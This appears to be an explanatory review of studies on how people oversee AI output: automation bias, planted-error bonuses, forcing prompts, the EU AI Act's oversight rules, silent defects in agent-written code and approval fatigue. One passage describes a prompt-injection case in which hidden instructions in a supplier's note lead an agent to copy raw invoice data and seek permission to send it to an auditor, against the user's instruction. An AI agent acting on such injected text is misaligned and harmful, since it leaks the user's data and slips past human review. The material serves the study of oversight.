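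More elaborate schemes, such as spot checks, prizes for high overall accuracy or comparisons with other reviewers, also have no upper limit on cost as errors disappear if they depend only on accuracy. But the minimum cost that Yin and colleagues prove for these schemes rises much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p if the reviewer is indifferent to risk. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% multiplies 1/p by a hundred but its logarithm by only three. A well-designed scheme might therefore cost far less than a flat payment per correct item.

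The model assumes payments can't be negative, so an employer can't fine reviewers for errors. In the example, a fine would have to equal the payment, which is £5.56 when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, but reviewers would seldom have to pay it. Even so, few employees would accept a fine that rose as the AI improved.

There is some evidence that people do put in less effort with a better AI. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters judged résumés with an AI's help. Those given a better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, while those given a worse one stayed more alert and improved with practice. The recruiters evidently responded to the quality of the AI, unlike Beck's participants, who had seen only three examples before the researchers started measuring.

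Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists possible responses by firms, including delaying adopting a better AI, dropping human review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Buying a worse AI makes little sense, since a better one usually leaves fewer violations in the final product. A better suggestion is to use an AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to look. If the AI's mistakes were all in doses, the pharmacist would find four violations in 40 comparisons, and each comparison would save 54 seconds.

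### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer insert errors into a small share of the AI's output and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The chance of earning the bonus then depends on how many errors the employer inserts rather than how many the AI makes.

Suppose one item in 20 contains a planted error, and checking an item still costs five pence and catches 90% of errors. A bonus of £1.11 for each planted error caught covers the cost of checking, because 1/20 × 0.9 × £1.11 is about five pence.

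| AI's error rate | Minimum payment for each correct item | Minimum bonus for each planted error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0.56 | £1.11 |
| 1% | £5.56 | £1.11 |
| 0.1% | £55.56 | £1.11 |

The employer pays the bonus on fewer than one item in 20, so the bonus costs about five pence per item whatever the error rate. The same errors could also help reviewers notice rare violations, as planted letters did in the search experiments.

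The scheme depends on reviewers being unable to tell planted errors from real ones. Otherwise, they can earn the bonus by looking only for the planted ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing mistakes the AI made in the past. Past mistakes are more realistic but harder to supply on demand. Their evidence is a proof and experiments on the cost of collecting data, so we don't yet know how professionals would respond; a pharmacist who checks leaflets out of concern for patients, for example, might not welcome a £1.11 bonus for each mistake.

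The problem also shrinks if the employer can observe effort directly. Software could record whether the pharmacist opened the approved text before accepting an edit. This wouldn't prove that they had read it, but the employer could see when they accepted an edit without opening the text.

### Prompts that interrupt a quick decision

A team can leave the reward unchanged and make it harder to approve an output without thinking. Such obstacles, called cognitive forcing functions, include delaying the AI's answer, making people ask for it, and requiring them to consider why it might be wrong. Earlier research found that these measures make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but that people tend to dislike the most effective ones.

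Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of prompt with 214 people who each reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, the AI produced a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in proposing it. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

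People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who considered what-if questions accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt, so this comparison doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. Using both prompts didn't help further.

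A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for participants' traits, is hard to interpret. It estimated that the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. But compared with the raw results, it also reversed the order of all four groups and made tasks with errors look easier than tasks without them, rather than harder. The analysis may have scored accurate answers as inaccurate and vice versa. If so, the odds of accurate feedback were about 2.2 times as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. Until someone checks this, the study can't show whether the prompt helped.

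The prompts didn't noticeably increase people's reported workload. People rated the what-if prompt as more helpful even though it had the worst results, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a prompt.

Asking what the AI assumed might help with some edits in the leaflet. In edit 17, where the AI added "with food", the question would draw attention to the two words that break criterion 3. But the pharmacist would first have to ask it about those words, and it wouldn't reveal a warning that the AI had removed.

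### Having to give a reason

The evidence for written justifications is stronger. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in a university data science course. Students spent 20 minutes writing a short research proposal, then GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave each of them eight suggestions on it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed ones cited an invented or misapplied theory, recommended irrelevant data, drew an illogical conclusion and proposed an unsuitable structure.

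The researchers assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 65 to also write a brief reason for each decision. One student in the second group didn't finish. Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They also accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% for the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

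If rejecting a flawed suggestion counts as a hit and rejecting a sound one counts as a false alarm, the hit rate rose from 35% to 59% while the false-alarm rate fell from 19% to 14%. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these averages, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. Students became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, whereas many of the remedies for rare targets mostly made people more willing to object.

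Requiring a separate decision on each suggestion did little to stop students from accepting all eight. In a third group, which could accept them all at once, 32% of students did so, compared with 31% of those who decided one at a time without giving reasons. Among students who also gave reasons, 16% accepted everything, though the difference between 31% and 16% narrowly missed statistical significance. All the students had seen a notice that AI content can include mistakes.

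Requiring written reasons for every decision also avoids the uneven effort in Beck's experiment, where only people who flagged an error had to type, so accepting was easier. Tao's students had to write something whether they accepted or rejected. A review tool that requires a comment for every rejection but none for an approval repeats the design that led Beck's participants to miss more errors.

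Students often gave little justification for their decisions. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed one. Of the students who rejected the suggestion with the dubious theory, only 14 mentioned that it was factually wrong. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted or had nothing to do with their hypothesis. These 18 made the right decision, but they might have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

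Tao and colleagues can't say whether giving reasons helped the students or whether the extra time did. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad, although general suspicion should have made them reject more of the sound ones too. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than usual, and the exercise was ungraded. A professional who has to justify hundreds of decisions a week might soon start pasting in the same reason each time.

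The time this remedy takes would limit how widely a team could use it. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without, or roughly 22 seconds more per suggestion. At that rate, one reason for each of the leaflet's 40 edits would add about 15 minutes, and one for each of the 320 comparisons would add nearly two hours.

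The pharmacist could give written reasons only for the criteria where a missed error is most dangerous, in a form that is harder to fake. Tao and colleagues recommend specifying what people should evaluate and what evidence they should look for. Since a reviewer can write "looks fine" without opening the approved text, criterion 2 might require the pharmacist to find the relevant warning in that text and copy it beside the edit.

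## Do people check an AI's work less carefully than a person's?

Sometimes they do, but the evidence is less consistent than warnings about over-trusting AI suggest. In one large experiment, teachers corrected a wrong mark less when they thought an AI had given it, but only if the mark was too low. In other studies, professionals gave an AI's advice too little weight.

### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. After twenty AI-edited leaflets without a problem, a pharmacist might stop opening the approved text and miss a deleted warning. Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or failing to act because the system gave no warning. A pharmacist with the approved text open might see that it has no instruction about food, and still accept the added words "with food" because the AI noted that the meaning hadn't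 changed.

Automation bias and complacency overlap. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates a weak form of the bias, in which people follow a system without checking evidence that is easily available, from a strong form, in which they follow it despite knowing the evidence against it. The weak form is close to complacency. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats the two terms as interchangeable.

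The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. Requiring the pharmacist to open the approved text would help with complacency, but not if the pharmacist has already read it and trusts the AI more than their own reading.

### Experiments with automated monitoring

Concern about this is much older than language models. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are poorly prepared to step in when it fails.

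*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Over four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation, 40 people did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some people, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either low or high throughout, while for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

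After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. People with several tasks apparently shifted their attention away from the one that seemed not to need it.

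Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice doesn't eliminate it. They also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

A pharmacist who reviews leaflets between phone calls is therefore probably at more risk than one who reviews them without interruption, though the second may still be at risk. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias even in people with a single task, and more of it when the automation's output was harder to verify. Checking 40 edits against eight criteria is a single task that requires a lot of verification.

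### How language models differ

In the flight simulation, people who paid attention could see a malfunction that the routine had missed, but a wrong dose in a well-written sentence looks like a right one until somebody compares it with the approved text. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that its answers were accurate. Clumsy writing is sometimes a clue that a human author's work is careless, but an AI that writes every sentence equally well doesn't provide that clue.

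Language models also produce far more material to check. Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human involvement. Agents generate plans, actions and results faster than anyone can review them, and they may ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

A long run of success is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the pharmacist has reviewed five leaflets, with 200 edits in total, and found no violations. Even if the pharmacist would have noticed every violation, the AI's true error rate could be as high as 1.5% of edits (the upper 95% confidence limit), or three violations in every five leaflets. If the pharmacist catches only 54% of violations, as in the original example, the rate could be as high as 2.8%, or about one violation per leaflet.

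Romeo and Conti describe research by Duan and colleagues, who found that people tend to carry trust over from one AI system to another but rarely assume that one person is reliable because another was. A pharmacy that switches to a new AI model might therefore keep reviewing as lightly as it did with the old one, before knowing whether the new model is as reliable.

These are reasons to expect careless checking, but a human colleague can also write fluently and have a long record of good work. A fair comparison has to keep the work the same and change only who people think produced it.

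### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five-part exercise in their own subject, with a list that labelled each part correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI grading system.

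The mark was always 5, and it was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the five parts were correct, so the student deserved 8 and the mark was too harsh. For others, only one part was correct, so the student deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

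| Suggested mark | Average error, "colleague" | Average error, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers who saw the harsh mark ended up further from the fair grade when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues put the increase in this distance at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%.

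When the mark was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

The AI label also accounted for only a small part of the teachers' error. When teachers thought a colleague had given the mark, they were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, or about half to two-thirds of the original error, although the list told them which parts were correct. The AI label added 0.2 to 0.3 points to that, and only for harsh marks. No group graded without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from seeing one. Some teachers may also have deliberately departed from the list, since several commented that grading should allow for illness or family circumstances.

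The teachers didn't have to search for errors, and each judged only one exercise, so no run of successes could have made them complacent. The experiment therefore mainly tests automation bias, the reluctance to overrule a system when the evidence is in plain view. It doesn't show whether the teachers would also have searched less carefully for errors in an AI's work.

The teachers deferred to the AI even though, as Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, they rated it as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague. These ratings make the paper's explanation hard to accept. It attributes about 73% of the effect to perceived ability, on the grounds that the AI label made a harsh marker seem more competent. But it also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios,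 though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying that choice.

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences could be due to chance. The result for confidence with technology is compatible with Beck's experiment, in which people keener on AI missed more errors.

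### When people defer and when they don't

Romeo and Conti's review helps explain why studies disagree. Experience is one of the best protections against following bad advice, but that protection is far from complete. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

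People are more likely to go along with a wrong answer if they see it before forming their own, and having less time to decide makes this worse. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and good first impressions also encourage deference. In one experiment, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it.

Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. In Horowitz and Kahn's study of 9,000 people, those with the least knowledge tended to reject an AI's advice, those with a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those with the most came closest to relying on it the right amount.

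People distrust a system more when they see it fail early or when its advice conflicts with their own judgement. Three studies in the review, one of which tested 124 police officers, found no general tendency to follow AI. Participants mostly accepted advice that matched what they already thought.

The best evidence of too little reliance on AI comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). Giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. When two readers rely on some of the same evidence, they can be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. The same radiologist could therefore dismiss the AI too quickly when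 it disagreed and be too reassured when it agreed.

In most of these studies, people received advice on a question they could have answered themselves. A pharmacist reviewing edits starts from the AI's finished wording, which is closer to seeing the AI's answer first. The pharmacist could reduce its influence by listing the doses and warnings in the approved text before opening the edits. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar remedy, in which people record their own view before they see the AI's, but these studies didn't test it on edited documents.

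Explanations from the AI are a less promising remedy. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced an AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists neglected the areas that weren't highlighted. Reviewers could similarly miss a warning that an AI had deleted from a leaflet if the software highlights the AI's other changes but doesn't show deletions.

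Warnings about specific weaknesses may do more. Kupfer and colleagues studied hiring decisions and found that telling people about possible errors in the system made them check its recommendations more thoroughly, while stressing their personal responsibility did not. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of those who had received a warning later said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 82% of those who hadn't. These self-reports don't establish that warned people caught more errors, however, and Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about instructions is a reason for caution.

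### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the way companies design agents makes this worse.

They argue that a person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while following the agent's plan, judging each step and deciding what to approve. The interface is usually built to display the agent's activity rather than to support the person's attention. In their account, as the agent takes over more of the work, the person gets less practice at it and loses track of what is happening. Over time the person becomes less able to recognise mistakes and so approves more of them.

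Those approvals can then affect the AI, because developers often use human feedback to train models. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of review harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a potential problem but have not measured it.

The most direct objection to Mitchell and colleagues' case is that these effects are modest and temporary. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it is running. They also say agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt.

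The older research supports part of this reply, because complacency persisted in experienced operators. It gives weaker support to the claim that overseeing AI causes a lasting loss of ability, since a person who stops looking closely because a system seems reliable might look closely again if given a reason. Some of the newer evidence is also indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite users who said they found it hard to stay engaged, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from checking one.

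Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest would be sensible even if the loss turned out to be small. One is for people to regularly do the underlying task without AI, so a pharmacist might edit an occasional leaflet by hand. Another is to watch for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. If the pharmacist's time per leaflet fell from 53 minutes to 20, the pharmacist might have become more efficient or might have stopped opening the approved text. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit whatever is measured.

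### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name, but it places its requirements on AI systems rather than directly on the people who review their output. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do this must be able to:

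- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

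Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal requirement that providers enable awareness of automation bias. Being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. A teacher could know about automation bias and still fail to raise a mark that an AI set too low, and an on-screen warning doesn't give a busy reviewer more time. The law also doesn't specify how to establish that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is "effective", or when overseers recognise automation bias.

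None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act. That list covers areas such as employment, education and credit, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so it could include an AI that grades students. The duties begin on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, toys and lifts, according to the CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. Software that only suggests edits to a leaflet may not count as high-risk, in which case the pharmacy would have to decide for itself how carefully someone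 should check the edits.

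## What happens when people review an AI agent's work against written requirements?

In the most direct experiment so far, programmers who had the requirements in front of them fixed only 39% of the violations that no automatic test revealed. Nearly all of them did some extra checking, but most failures happened because their checks didn't cover the requirement the AI had broken.

### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

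Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to build six small features in Python using a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits code by itself). Most rated themselves as intermediate programmers. Each task came with a brief that listed all the requirements, and participants could reopen it at any time. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand over the code only once it passed automatic checks, and the researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

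The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Participants did two rounds of three tasks and saw their results from the first round before starting the second. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, failed the automatic checks in another, and had a silent defect in the third. A silent defect is a violation that causes no failed test, error message or other visible signal. One person did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 cases to analyse.

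Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Seeing their results may have helped, but practice may have too, and there was no comparison group that didn't see results. One participant said the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Reviewers at work seldom get such a clear hint that something is wrong.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

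### A refund that ordinary tests miss

In one task, the agent had to write code that worked out how much each member owed. Approved charges counted towards the total, refunds reduced it, and cancelled charges had no effect. The silent defect made the code ignore refunds as if they were cancellations. With some made-up amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
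|---|---|---|
| A £50 charge | £50 | £50 |
| A £50 charge and a cancelled £30 charge | £50 | £50 |
| A £50 charge and a £50 refund | £0 | £50 |

Only the last test exposes the defect. The code gives the right answer on the first two, however many times a programmer runs them. Rerunning the example in the brief or asking the agent to check its own code might not reveal the problem either, but a careful reading of the code could.

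Nine of the 12 people who got this defect fixed it, the best result for any task. The worst result was on a timetable task, where only one person in 12 fixed the defect. The code treated back-to-back classes as overlapping and merged them. The billing requirements mention refunds, so someone checking them one by one might think to test a refund. To find the timetable defect by testing, a reviewer had to think of a class that starts at the exact minute another ends.

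Results varied so much between tasks that the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. If the six defects were a random sample of all silent defects, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about 15% to 64%.

### Where the reviews broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, tests and edits to work out how far each review got.

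| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Did further checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The 43 failures and 28 successes add up to the paper's total of 71 cases. In 26 of the successes, the participant had tested for a relevant risk and found evidence of the defect. The paper's text attributes the other two successes to reading and editing the code, but a figure caption attributes one of them to a generic check.

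These stages closely match the three failures that can cause a miss in the leaflet example. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant made no visible check that could have exposed the defect. In some of those cases, the participant may have mentally compared the code with the right requirement and missed the defect, but the researchers couldn't observe this. In five other failures, the participant made such a check but misread the result, and in the remaining four, the participant failed to fix the problem.

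Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 49% of cases, recognised the defect in 86% of those, and fixed 87% of the defects they recognised. The leaflet example assumed 60%, 90% and 90% for these rates. If participants had produced the evidence in every case and the later rates had stayed the same, they would have fixed about 53 of the 71 defects. If they had produced no more evidence but had recognised and fixed every defect it revealed, the total would have risen only from 28 to 37. The estimate of 53 is probably too high, because people who didn't think of the right test may also have been worse at interpreting its result.

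Participants went beyond the required checks about 92% of the time in both rounds. They improved most clearly at recognising defects. Among those who produced evidence revealing a defect, 11 of 15 understood it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. More people also chose a relevant test in the second round, but that increase could be due to chance.

A pharmacist can't test a leaflet by running it. The closest equivalent of a passed test is a clean spelling check or a good readability score, and neither would show that edit 17 adds advice about food. The pharmacist would see the addition by opening the approved text, which is easier than devising a test for a refund.

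### Confident and wrong

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the code met them. (These aren't necessarily the same 34 cases in which nobody made a revealing check.) Average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after participants saw their first results.

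Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. They averaged 4.14 when people fixed a silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the rating was on average 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. But people gave these ratings at the end of the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel they had checked more thoroughly.

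People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time probably went to repairing the code, so this doesn't show that another five minutes of checking would have caught the rest. People averaged 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, which almost all of them failed, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where most succeeded.

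Reviewers who caught the defect also spent more of the task not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who missed it), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged diligence by how constantly people typed might therefore reward those who missed the defect. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

### Does a visible failure wake people up?

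Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said finding an invented article among an AI's citations "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested whether this renewed attention would last.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The paper's overall rate of 40% for these 35 cases implies 14 fixes, not 13, so these counts probably miss one. The missing fix most likely belongs to the first group, since 13 of 24 reproduces one of the paper's p-values, and adding it would hardly change the comparison.

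Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that renewed attention fades quickly. But participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the benefit had worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level, not fallen to 9%. The 11 cases also came from only six people, so the low rate may reflect those people and their tasks more than attention. Overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

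### When every step is allowed but the result isn't

A reviewer can also check the latest action correctly and still approve a violation, because the problem lies in what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an external auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the violation. Similarly, 40 edits to the leaflet can each be acceptable but together push it over its word limit.

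The researchers had 80 volunteers decide whether to approve an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each person used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. The table gives the results. Sensitivity (d′) and the response threshold were calculated from the overall rates, counting a refusal as flagging a violation.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Sensitivity (d′) | Response threshold |
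|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| The user's original instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the result of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 1.8 | 0.2 |

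With more information, people became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, and also more willing to refuse. The third interface added the user's instructions and the log together, so it is unclear from these results whether seeing the written requirement alone would have helped.

The fourth interface added no new facts. It showed a sentence saying, for example, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor, and left the reviewer to judge whether that broke the instructions. After adjustment, the share of unsafe requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People also decided about five seconds faster. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each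 of the two interfaces.

A summary like this can also mislead a reviewer who trusts it. The statements in the experiment were always correct, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would produce them in practice, it detected 107 of 120 violations, reported missing evidence for six and overlooked seven. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have had no warning about those seven.

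The tradeoff would be different at work, where most requests are legitimate. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people approve and refuse at the same rates as in the experiment. Compared with the short description, the fourth interface would stop about three more unsafe requests but block about 58 more legitimate ones. That might be worthwhile for payments to strangers but not for routine file edits. The rates would probably also change, since people tend to miss more violations when violations are rare.

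### The work of checking

Using AI can make a task easier overall and still leave people with tiring work. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people do three Python tasks. The experiment compared working without AI with three ways of using the same model: inline code suggestions, a chat window, and structured prompts. With AI, people finished faster, wrote more correct code and reported less workload. But their stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the burden of checking the AI's work statistically explained part of the rise.

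The researchers measured that burden, which they call verification load, by combining failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, how much code people rewrote, pauses, and switches between activities. They assigned the type of AI help but not the load itself, so load and fatigue may each increase the other, since a tired programmer pauses more and makes more mistakes.

Treating a low verification load as the goal would also be risky. Pauses count towards the load in this study, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed silent defects spent more of their time not typing. A tool could reduce pauses by making checking easier or by encouraging people not to check.

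People may not notice how much work checking takes. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 developers tried to understand code with and without AI while responding to a signal, a common way to measure mental workload. AI help significantly affected their response times, but not how demanding they rated the task. With so few people, though, the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

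Evidence from outside programming is weaker. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,488 US workers that involved the consultancy BCG. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing it too much. The risk was highest among people who used several tools or supervised several agents. The question covered every kind of use, so the survey doesn't show how much of the fatigue came from reviewing.

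### Did developers ignore half of the AI's suggestions?

Fan's experiment included suggestions that appear while a person types. People seem to barely check these, judging by one statistic in Flow Labs' *Cognitive Load. The Hidden Cost of Moving Fast with AI*, which describes an experiment in which half of AI code suggestions "went entirely unseen". Flow Labs infers that checking is far from systematic "even when suggestions are accepted".

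In *An Eye for AI*, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) tracked the eyes of 35 professional and student developers as they programmed. The developers looked at only about half of the AI suggestions, for about 0.9 seconds each on average. They used fewer than a quarter of those, or at most about 12 of every 100 suggestions they were shown.

The 0.9-second average includes all the rejected suggestions, so it doesn't show how closely developers looked at the ones they accepted, which is what matters for review. The paper's abstract doesn't say that developers accepted code without looking at it. These tools offer suggestions unprompted, so a developer may ignore one only because they already knew what to type. Ignoring a suggestion also keeps it out of the program, whereas a pharmacist who skips an edit leaves a possible violation in the leaflet.

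In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggests code to students and occasionally gives them a question to check whether they are paying attention. Students who accepted more suggestions did worse on these checks, and those who spent longer on the suggestions did better. The researchers did not control how students used the suggestions, so weaker students may simply have accepted more of them.

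### Approval fatigue

Agents that act on a person's computer often ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle these requests. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

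Those are self-reports, and people may describe themselves too favorably. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better sign of fatigue would be an approval rate that stayed high for requests known to be unsafe.

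In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is sensible if attention is limited, and it follows the cost-benefit rule for skipping comparisons. But it offers little protection when a dangerous request looks routine, as in the auditor's file.

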